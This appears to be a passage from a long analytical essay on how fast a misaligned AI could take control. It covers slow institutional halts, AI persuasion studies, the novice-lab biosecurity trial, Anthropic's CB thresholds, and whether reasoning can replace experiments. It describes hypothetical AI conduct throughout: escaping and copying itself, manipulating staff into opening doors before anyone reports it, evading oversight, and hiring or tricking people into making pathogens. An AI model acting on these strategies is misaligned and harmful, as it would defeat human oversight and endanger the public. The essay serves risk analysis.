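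All these halts, including California's suspension of Cruise, followed publicly known accidents. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX more than four months after its first crash, which killed 189 people. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, and Japan could import gas and oil to replace nuclear power. The aircraft and reactors also could not conceal their faults or argue against the decision. If Japan had also needed every other nuclear country to close its reactors, the closures would probably never have happened.

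A halt to AI would resemble these cases most closely if the dangerous system ran in one company's data centres and had already caused a visible accident, because the company or its government could then act alone. If the AI had escaped, as Sable does in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and copied itself to computers in twenty countries, many organisations would have to act together to stop it. That situation would be much closer to the one in MIRI's essay.

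In its essay, MIRI answers the objection that people could stop AI by arguing that they might not do so. This is fair, but past halts are evidence of how people act in practice. They suggest that regulators can act within days of an obvious disaster, but much more slowly on a warning that is open to dispute.

### Can AI persuade people faster than they can deliberate?

An AI might not have to wait for institutions if it could persuade the people in them to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight in loss-of-control scenarios. Several large experiments have measured how persuasive AI is, but none has tested an AI pursuing a goal of its own.

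AI is already better than skilled people at persuasion in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, AI moved opinions by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, moved them by 8.3. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them raised this to 9.7, but the improvement could have been chance. Professional fundraisers from a British firm moved opinions by 6.9 points.

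The AI's advantage came from speed. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. It was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

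For an AI trying to take control, what people did would matter more than what they thought. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after conversations lasting about seven minutes. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that AI is better at getting sympathisers to act than at getting opponents to. In the fundraising part of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants gave away 21p more of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a professional. Neither effect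 on giving was detectable four and a half months later.

Deliberate manipulation can also work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with conversations about public policy, money and health. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the size of the effect varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

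A chatbot had much less influence on people who were using it for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After a month of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the single conversation by about 21.

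The secret campaign failed partly because the assistant had few chances to promote basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But they tested only a restrained instruction, not a model its developers had trained to persuade.

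A plan that needs the lasting support of millions of people looks slow and risky for an AI, because its messages would reach few people at a time, most of the effect would fade, and many listeners would be suspicious. Persuading one employee to open a door looks much easier. The effect may fade within ten months, but it only has to last until the employee acts. An AI that gives advice also has frequent chances to persuade people, because its users ask for its opinion all day.

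The main risk for the AI is that someone reports it. Suppose each person it approaches agrees with probability p, reports the approach with probability q, and otherwise does nothing. If it can keep approaching new people, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

p / (p + q).

With p at 2% and q at 1%, the AI succeeds two times in three. If staff training raises q to 10%, it succeeds one time in six. These numbers are invented, and the experiments cannot supply real ones, because signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, whereas helping an AI escape could end someone's career or send them to prison. Still, the formula shows why a low success rate would not make an organisation safe, and why it helps to make refusals easy to report.

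### One decision or all of them

The delay depends largely on how many institutions have to act. Suppose ten institutions decide independently, each with the same chance of deciding in any month and an average wait of 12 months. On average, the first decides after about five weeks and the last after nearly three years. For k institutions with an average wait of T each, the average wait is T/k for the first decision and T(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) for the last.

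An AI that needs only one willing company or government therefore waits five weeks, while people who need all ten companies or governments to agree on a shutdown wait three years. But if the AI needs ten permits and any one regulator can block it, the people trying to stop it have the advantage by the same arithmetic.

Slow institutions should delay the gradual handover that Critch and Tsimerman describe more than any other scenario, because it requires so many separate decisions. Even there, competition weakens the effect, since countries that refuse to give AI more power don't prevent others from doing so and may fall behind them. The extra years also help only if people use them to keep alternatives to AI working, because reversing course gets harder as those alternatives disappear. Planning disputes and local opposition could also slow the building of many robots and factories, unless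 a government decides to override them. Slow institutions should matter less in AI 2027, where the AI needs little more than the trust of one government.

Slow institutions would barely delay a software intelligence explosion inside one company, because it would need no customers and, in most places, no permit. Those outside the company would mostly help the AI by delaying the people who might intervene. The company's own managers could stop the process with a single decision, but they would be under the competitive pressure that MIRI's essay describes. Slow institutions would also help an attack through existing networks, since it could finish before governments agreed on what had happened.

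Waiting is also risky for a misaligned AI. AI companies usually replace their leading models within months, so a model that spent ten years earning the trust of cautious institutions would probably be replaced by a successor with different goals. Slow adoption could therefore push such an AI to act early, while it was weaker and more likely to fail visibly. This protection would disappear if each generation of AI helped train the next and passed on its goals.

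## How much laboratory work stands between AI and an engineered pandemic?

An attack with a contagious pathogen would need neither existing weapons nor new factories. The pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, so an attacker would have to make only a small quantity. If every infected person infected two others, the thirtieth round of infection would reach about a billion people. Each round takes time, however, and real outbreaks slow down as people isolate or become immune.

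Making the first small quantity of a pathogen takes skilled physical work, which an AI would have to get people or machines to do. An engineered pandemic therefore falls between the scenarios that use existing equipment and those that require a million robots to be built first. An attack using a pathogen that scientists already understand follows the known-science pathway, while designing a new pathogen would be a new-science project.

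### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down because it comes from practice, context or muscle memory. A technician may read in a procedure that something should be mixed gently, but can learn how gently only from experience. Many people who study biological weapons find this reassuring, because someone with good instructions and no experience would probably fail.

Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think the reassurance is misplaced. Their paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argues that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty.

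| Skill | Rough time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Hand techniques with a clear measure of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have known fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a failure nobody has documented | Years |

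Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that some of it may not be needed to cause harm. The easier skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. The times in the table come from the SecureBio scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not from an experiment.

### A trial with 153 novices

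*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no technical teaching. They had goals instead of instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

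The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed a core set of three. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, and AI users finished that task about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

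Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core set, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The top of that range would raise the internet group's 6.6% completion rate to about 15%. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but the models of mid-2025 probably couldn't turn most novices into competent technicians within eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

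So few people completed the core set that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The trial was partly easier than a real project because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks. But participants also could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, which made the trial harder than a project run by an AI with money to pay for both.

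The result also gives mixed support to Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But very few people completed all three core tasks, so learning one skill in a few weeks is much easier than learning a whole workflow.

Poor advice explains part of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for another of the core tasks. That task began with a choice of materials and procedure that people could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded and 17 still failed. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about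 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is generous, since the people who planned well may also have been better with their hands.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published one of similar size with newer models or with experienced biologists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial result, in which AI made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than novices' success if laboratory skill is only one of several barriers.

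### Written tests

AI does far better on written questions and computer tasks. The trial began as a check on one such result, according to a METR post (2026) by one of its authors. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study, in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

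Part of the gap comes from how people write tests. An exam question contains the relevant facts, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which facts are relevant or notice that an answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that routine laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks made from published charts may leave out. OpenAI's test uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, but still measures interpretation rather than manual skill.

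### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is before they release it, usually without time for an eight-week trial. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September, defines the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. CB-1 roughly matches the known-science pathway and CB-2 the new-science pathway.

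Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1, though it calls this a cautious assumption because nobody can be fully confident either way. It has judged that none has reached CB-2. In June, Anthropic called that judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

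For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. In chemistry, two experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found that the model presented guesses as figures and gave quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew the subject were more likely to catch these errors.

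In a defensive exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist, either a specialist or a generalist, with an expert in using AI. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With AI, a competent biologist from outside the specialty could apparently come close to a specialist's plan, at least on paper.

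These exercises assess plans and designs, so they have the same weakness as other written tests. Anthropic increasingly doubts that scores on one of its automated design tests indicate whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to stop using that test.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, doubts the method for a different reason. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees with Anthropic that its November model, Mythos 5.2, probably remains below CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have changed its mind, and says it collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". Each model does slightly better than the last, but he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, producing a sudden jump, and he is not convinced these tests would reveal it in advance.

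Steady progress on individual steps could produce such a jump. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, the whole plan is right about 11% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. A test that scored the steps separately would show a gradual rise from 80% to 99%, while the chance of a complete plan rose more than eightfold. The models are saving more and more expert time. In the exercises for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders thought teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the plans still contain serious flaws, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

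### Could an AI get people to do the work?

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI can help a person who wants to do laboratory work. A misaligned AI whose goal was to engineer a pandemic would instead need a person to do the laboratory work for it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a superintelligence could solve this problem quickly. In an online debate, he argued that it could earn or steal a great deal of money and break into nearly every computer system within days or weeks. It could then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people into making and releasing new pandemics. Byrnes expected that last step to be fairly quick too, though he gave no figure and said he had not thought very hard about the details. His opponent replied that real experiments fail, that failures have serious consequences, and that people would act once they caught an AI. Much of their disagreement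 was about a separate question, whether the AI would survive the collapse it had caused.

The trial of novices is weak evidence against Byrnes, because an AI with money could hire people who already had the skills instead of training undergraduates working alone. Trained people are also better at recognising an AI's mistakes, but they are more likely to notice that a project is dangerous and have more to lose by joining it. The persuasion experiments tested much smaller requests than joining such a project, such as signing a petition.

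Skill shortens the delay by reducing the number of failed attempts. Suppose a project has three stages, each attempt at a stage takes a month, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected time is 3/p months. If p is 20%, the project takes 15 months on average and includes 12 failures. If p is 90%, it takes about three months and usually includes no more than one failure. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sceptic who imagines novices and a pessimist who imagines professionals can reach very different estimates without disagreeing about the biology.

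An AI could also pay several teams to work at the same time, which would shorten the wait but increase the risk of discovery. A worker who asks what the experiment is for may be a greater danger to the AI than a failed attempt. If each team had a 5% chance of success and a 5% chance of exposing the project, 20 independent teams would give a 64% chance of at least one success and the same chance of at least one exposure.

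Testing a new pathogen adds further delay. Scientists know from past outbreaks how a familiar disease behaves in people, but they can't be sure how a new one would behave until someone tests it. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 includes this verification, along with design and production. The delay might be months for a capable team using known science and much longer for a new pathogen, unless the AI could predict the results. No published experiment has measured either delay.

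### Automated and contract laboratories

A laboratory run by machines would need fewer skilled workers. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that this reduces the tacit knowledge users need, but the system still depends on human expertise. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and the scientists did not test whether a novice could use the system for dangerous work. Such a laboratory would do much of the routine handling for a misaligned AI, but the AI would still need human staff, who might notice something odd.

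Machines also do not remove the need to decide which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this skill with 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug research and genomics. It gave five AI agents the evidence available at the time and compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A laboratory's own decision is not always the best, so 41% may understate the agents' ability. Even so, these agents would probably waste many rounds of experiments if they ran a laboratory today.

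AI can still improve laboratory work once results start coming in. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made one routine procedure 79 times as efficient. A procedure that yields more material from the same effort leaves more room for error, which could help an unskilled worker as much as an expert.

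Contract laboratories already carry out experiments for customers, who do not need tacit knowledge because the laboratory's staff have it. But customers have to wait in a queue, pay, and give the laboratory enough information to do the work, all of which leaves records. Staff can refuse a job or ask who the customer is, and some suppliers screen orders for dangerous material. If a contract laboratory replaced its staff with machines, it could work through the night and run more experiments at once, but fewer people would see what customers were ordering. Preventing misuse would then depend much more on checking customers and their requests.

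## Can reasoning replace experiments?

The better an AI could predict experimental results, the fewer orders it would have to place with a laboratory. An AI that could work out the right design on a computer might need one order instead of fifty, which would avoid a lot of waiting and give the laboratory's staff only one chance to notice something odd.

### A falling apple

Yudkowsky made the boldest version of this argument in the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. Stars all over the galaxy start to flicker, one each second, and people on Earth read the pattern as binary digits. About four million digits arrive in seven weeks, which is less data than a typical phone photograph. These people are much cleverer than real ones, and they have years to study each picture the digits encode. They work out the physics of the beings who sent the message and conclude that they themselves live in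 a simulation on those beings' computer. They eventually talk their way onto the beings' internet and trick someone into mixing vials that produce tiny machines. From the first conversation to the finished machines, half a billion years pass for the people and three days for the beings outside. The people represent a superintelligence, and the beings humanity.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

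The claim rests on information theory. On average, one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So k bits can at best single out one of 2^k equally likely possibilities. Twenty bits can be enough to find one in a million, and an uncompressed colour frame from a basic webcam contains about seven million bits. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be close to what human scientists achieve. He makes exceptions for bits that repeat what earlier bits showed, which add nothing, and for bits that have no correlation with some quantity, which reveal nothing about it.

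Those exceptions matter a great deal for the apple. The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that a webcam records almost nothing about how objects attract each other. Newton held that all masses do, but two apples on a video fall side by side without drifting together, which looks like evidence against him. The attraction exists, but it is far too weak to see. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is

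F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Over ten seconds, this force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, while a single pixel might cover a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in the apples' mass, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A longer video would hardly help, because after 2,000 frames, another frame shows little that is new. To measure the force between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with heavy balls and a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's took even finer measurements. Mercury's orbit, for example, departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

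The frames would also fit many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the whole scene might be fake. Both pictures in titotal's article were computer graphics, and the programs that drew them contained no theory of gravity.

The spaceship example partly supports Yudkowsky's view, though. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box could not tell steady acceleration from gravity, so a superintelligence might well come up with general relativity as one possibility among many. But it could not tell whether the theory was true, and titotal thinks a deduction matters only if an AI can use it to achieve something.

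### What Einstein already had

As titotal grants, a real AI could read most of what scientists have published, including general relativity, so it would not have to start from an apple. Whether reasoning can replace experiments depends on how much the AI could add to that record by thinking.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether reasoning can replace experiments. According to an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most of the ideas it would need had been published by 1911. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry decades earlier, Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury did not move as Newton's theory predicted.

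Einstein's own progress supports Yudkowsky's view of what reasoning can do, because he found and corrected a mistaken prediction before anyone could test it by observation. In 1911 he predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, but the angle he gave was about half the right one. German astronomers travelled to Russia to check it during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned them. Einstein doubled his prediction when he completed general relativity in 1915, and British astronomers confirmed the new figure at an eclipse in 1919.

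In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for the 1919 eclipse did not hold up any real progress, because general relativity already explained Mercury's orbit. They say human scientists insist on new observations to protect themselves from hindsight, wishful thinking and cheating, and that a better reasoner would not need this safeguard. The argument is persuasive for general relativity, which had no adjustable number that Einstein could tune to fit Mercury, but less so for a system that generates millions of theories, because some of them will fit the old data by luck.

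Passing Hassabis's test would show that an AI can find a deep theory when the decisive observations are already in the record. It would reveal much less about problems for which nobody has made those observations. A failure would be ambiguous, because there may be too little text from before 1911 to train a capable model. The testers would also have to avoid giving hints, since asking for a theory of gravity based on curved space would give away most of the answer.

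### Ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. They expect the waits to be much shorter than most people assume, because a good reasoner would keep looking for ways around them.

Sometimes the parts of an answer are already in print, but nobody has put them together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while unrelated papers described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. He suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every paper might find thousands of such links. But Swanson got only a promising idea from his reading, and doctors still needed the trial to find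 out whether the treatment worked.

Often the scientific record does not contain the necessary fact. According to *BioReason Pro*, a paper on predicting what proteins do, laboratory experiments have confirmed the functions of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins, because the tests are slow and expensive. An AI can guess what many of the others do from their resemblance to tested proteins, but the guesses get worse as the resemblance gets weaker.

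Simulation can replace some of the missing tests. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that modern AIs sometimes learn to control robots purely in simulation. The physics of legs and wheels is fairly cheap to compute, but the physics of molecules is not. Physicists know the equation that governs electrons, and solving it exactly means keeping track of every combination of places the electrons could be. If a grid has ten points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible places, and N electrons have

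1,000^N = 10^(3N)

combinations. A single water molecule has ten electrons and needs 10^30 numbers, more than all the world's computers could store. Two water molecules need 10^60.

Chemists therefore use approximations. With one common method, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. If 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take a million minutes, or about two years. With a more accurate method, whose computing time grows with the fourth power, the same increase would turn one minute into about 190 years.

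A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing molecules that are easy to simulate and leaving generous safety margins. A superintelligence might also find much better approximations. Nobody knows how accurate a fast method could become, so the huge amount of computation that today's methods need doesn't prove that experiments will always be necessary. But even a perfect simulation needs accurate starting information, such as which impurities are in a particular sample of metal.

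In chaotic systems, small errors in that information grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with error ε reaches an unacceptable error Δ after

d × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and a million times more accurately by about 40. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in the smallest gusts and eddies grow much faster. An AI could often avoid relying on such forecasts by adjusting its plans as it went, but this is itself a feedback loop, and the AI would have to wait for results before each adjustment.

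Good experimental design can replace several rounds of testing with one. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A technician who tests half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, finds the bad sample in ten rounds. The technician could instead give each sample a ten-digit binary number and test ten pools at the same time, one for each digit, with each pool containing every sample that has a 1 in that position. A contaminated pool means the bad sample's number has a 1 there, and a clean pool means it has a 0, so a single round identifies the sample. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to use such methods far more often than people do, running many complicated tests at once and working out afterwards what the combined results mean.

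Pooling works here because all 1,000 samples exist at the start, but it does not help when one step produces the material for the next. A biologist who wants to know how a drug affects a mouse's grandchildren has to wait for two generations of mice, however clever the design of the study.

Another way to save time is to build faster instruments. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that an AI could direct them without waiting for laboratory staff. Whether a new instrument is worth building depends on how long it takes to develop. If a project needs n rounds of latency L, and B months of work on an instrument would make each round f times faster, the total falls from nL to

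B + nL/f.

If a project needs 30 rounds of experiments lasting a month each, first developing an instrument that works ten times faster would shorten it from 30 months to nine. Six of those nine months would be spent developing the instrument, which would need experiments of its own. Nobody has made bacteria like the ones Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so B is unknown in that case.

The Human Genome Project shows how much people can gain by working on the slowest step. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The project still took 13 years, however, and it was unusually easy to speed up because many machines could read different pieces of DNA at the same time.

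A designer who can't tell which of several theories is true can sometimes build something that works under all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the engineers behind GPS designed their satellites to keep time either with or without Einstein's corrections. This is easy with two possibilities, but if a device depends on ten unknown quantities and each has three plausible values, the designer has to allow for 3^10, or 59,049, combinations.

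They also compare software, which programmers release half-finished and then repair, with space probes, which engineers design carefully because they can't easily send another. People do substitute thought for trial and error when errors are expensive. But engineers also spend years testing parts on the ground, so a probe that works on its first flight has usually been through many rounds of testing.

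### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei gave his own account of these obstacles in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much a little more intelligence adds when something else is scarce. His list has five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed, and cells, animals and machines cannot always go faster.
- Some data do not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
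- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, permits and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The AI Amodei has in mind is, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a definition that *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats from his earlier essay. Yet he expects it to speed up biological discovery only about tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. On Cotra's measure, that is about ten years of progress per calendar year. It would transform medicine, but it is far slower than the takeoff in which centuries of technology arrive within months. Amodei also thinks the limits on this speed loosen over time, as AI finds ways to work around them.

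His estimate concerns an AI that works with scientists and regulators for the public good. A misaligned AI could skip ethics approval and clinical trials, but the other four factors would still apply to it.

### Fifty years of measurements behind AlphaFold

Protein folding is the best-known case of computation replacing a laboratory measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape with X-rays could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve this problem, and says they have been quieter since AlphaFold 2.

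AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from measured examples rather than working them out from the laws of physics. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured and collected since 1971 in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Replacing them would cost $17 billion at the commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure. The model also requires large collections of amino acid sequences, because it compares each protein with related ones from other species. Parts of the chain that change together during evolution often touch each other in the folded shape. Microsoft, which has released its own protein collection, traces such collections back to 1965, when Margaret Dayhoff published an atlas of the 65 proteins whose sequences were then known.

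Both sides can use this history. DeepMind got more than a thousand predictions out of every measured structure, so the Protein Data Bank contained far more information than biologists had extracted. The OpenFold project later retrained the same kind of model on only about 10,000 structures and came fairly close to full accuracy. Perhaps scientists with better methods could have solved the problem decades earlier with a fraction of the experiments, but they would still have needed thousands. Few other fields have an archive as large and consistent, and an AI predicting how a new protein would behave inside a living person would have much less data to learn from.

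### What a success rate of 11% means

AI can now design proteins that do not exist in nature, which are a harder test of its predictions than familiar proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes using general-purpose models to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs have to do. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

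The average combines very different results for the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successes for the easiest target, then 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from about 28% to under 2%.

Anthropic had reported a higher rate in August. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models written guidance, a computing budget and a list of targets. The models worked for 24 to 48 hours with no human input on design decisions, running specialised design programs and ranking 30 designs per target. Two contract laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Typical industry campaigns succeed 10% to 15% of the time, according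 to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

The success rate determines how many designs a laboratory has to test. If each design works with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Designs | Share that bound | Number to test for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
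| Hypothetical older method | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| GPT-6.2, hardest target (if evenly divided) | 1.6% | 190 |
| GPT-6.2, all targets | 10.9% | 26 |
| RFdiffusion, a specialised model, in its original paper | 19% | 15 |
| Claude models | 27% | 10 |

The RFdiffusion figure comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese report that compares it with OpenAI's result. The rates come from different targets and laboratories, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

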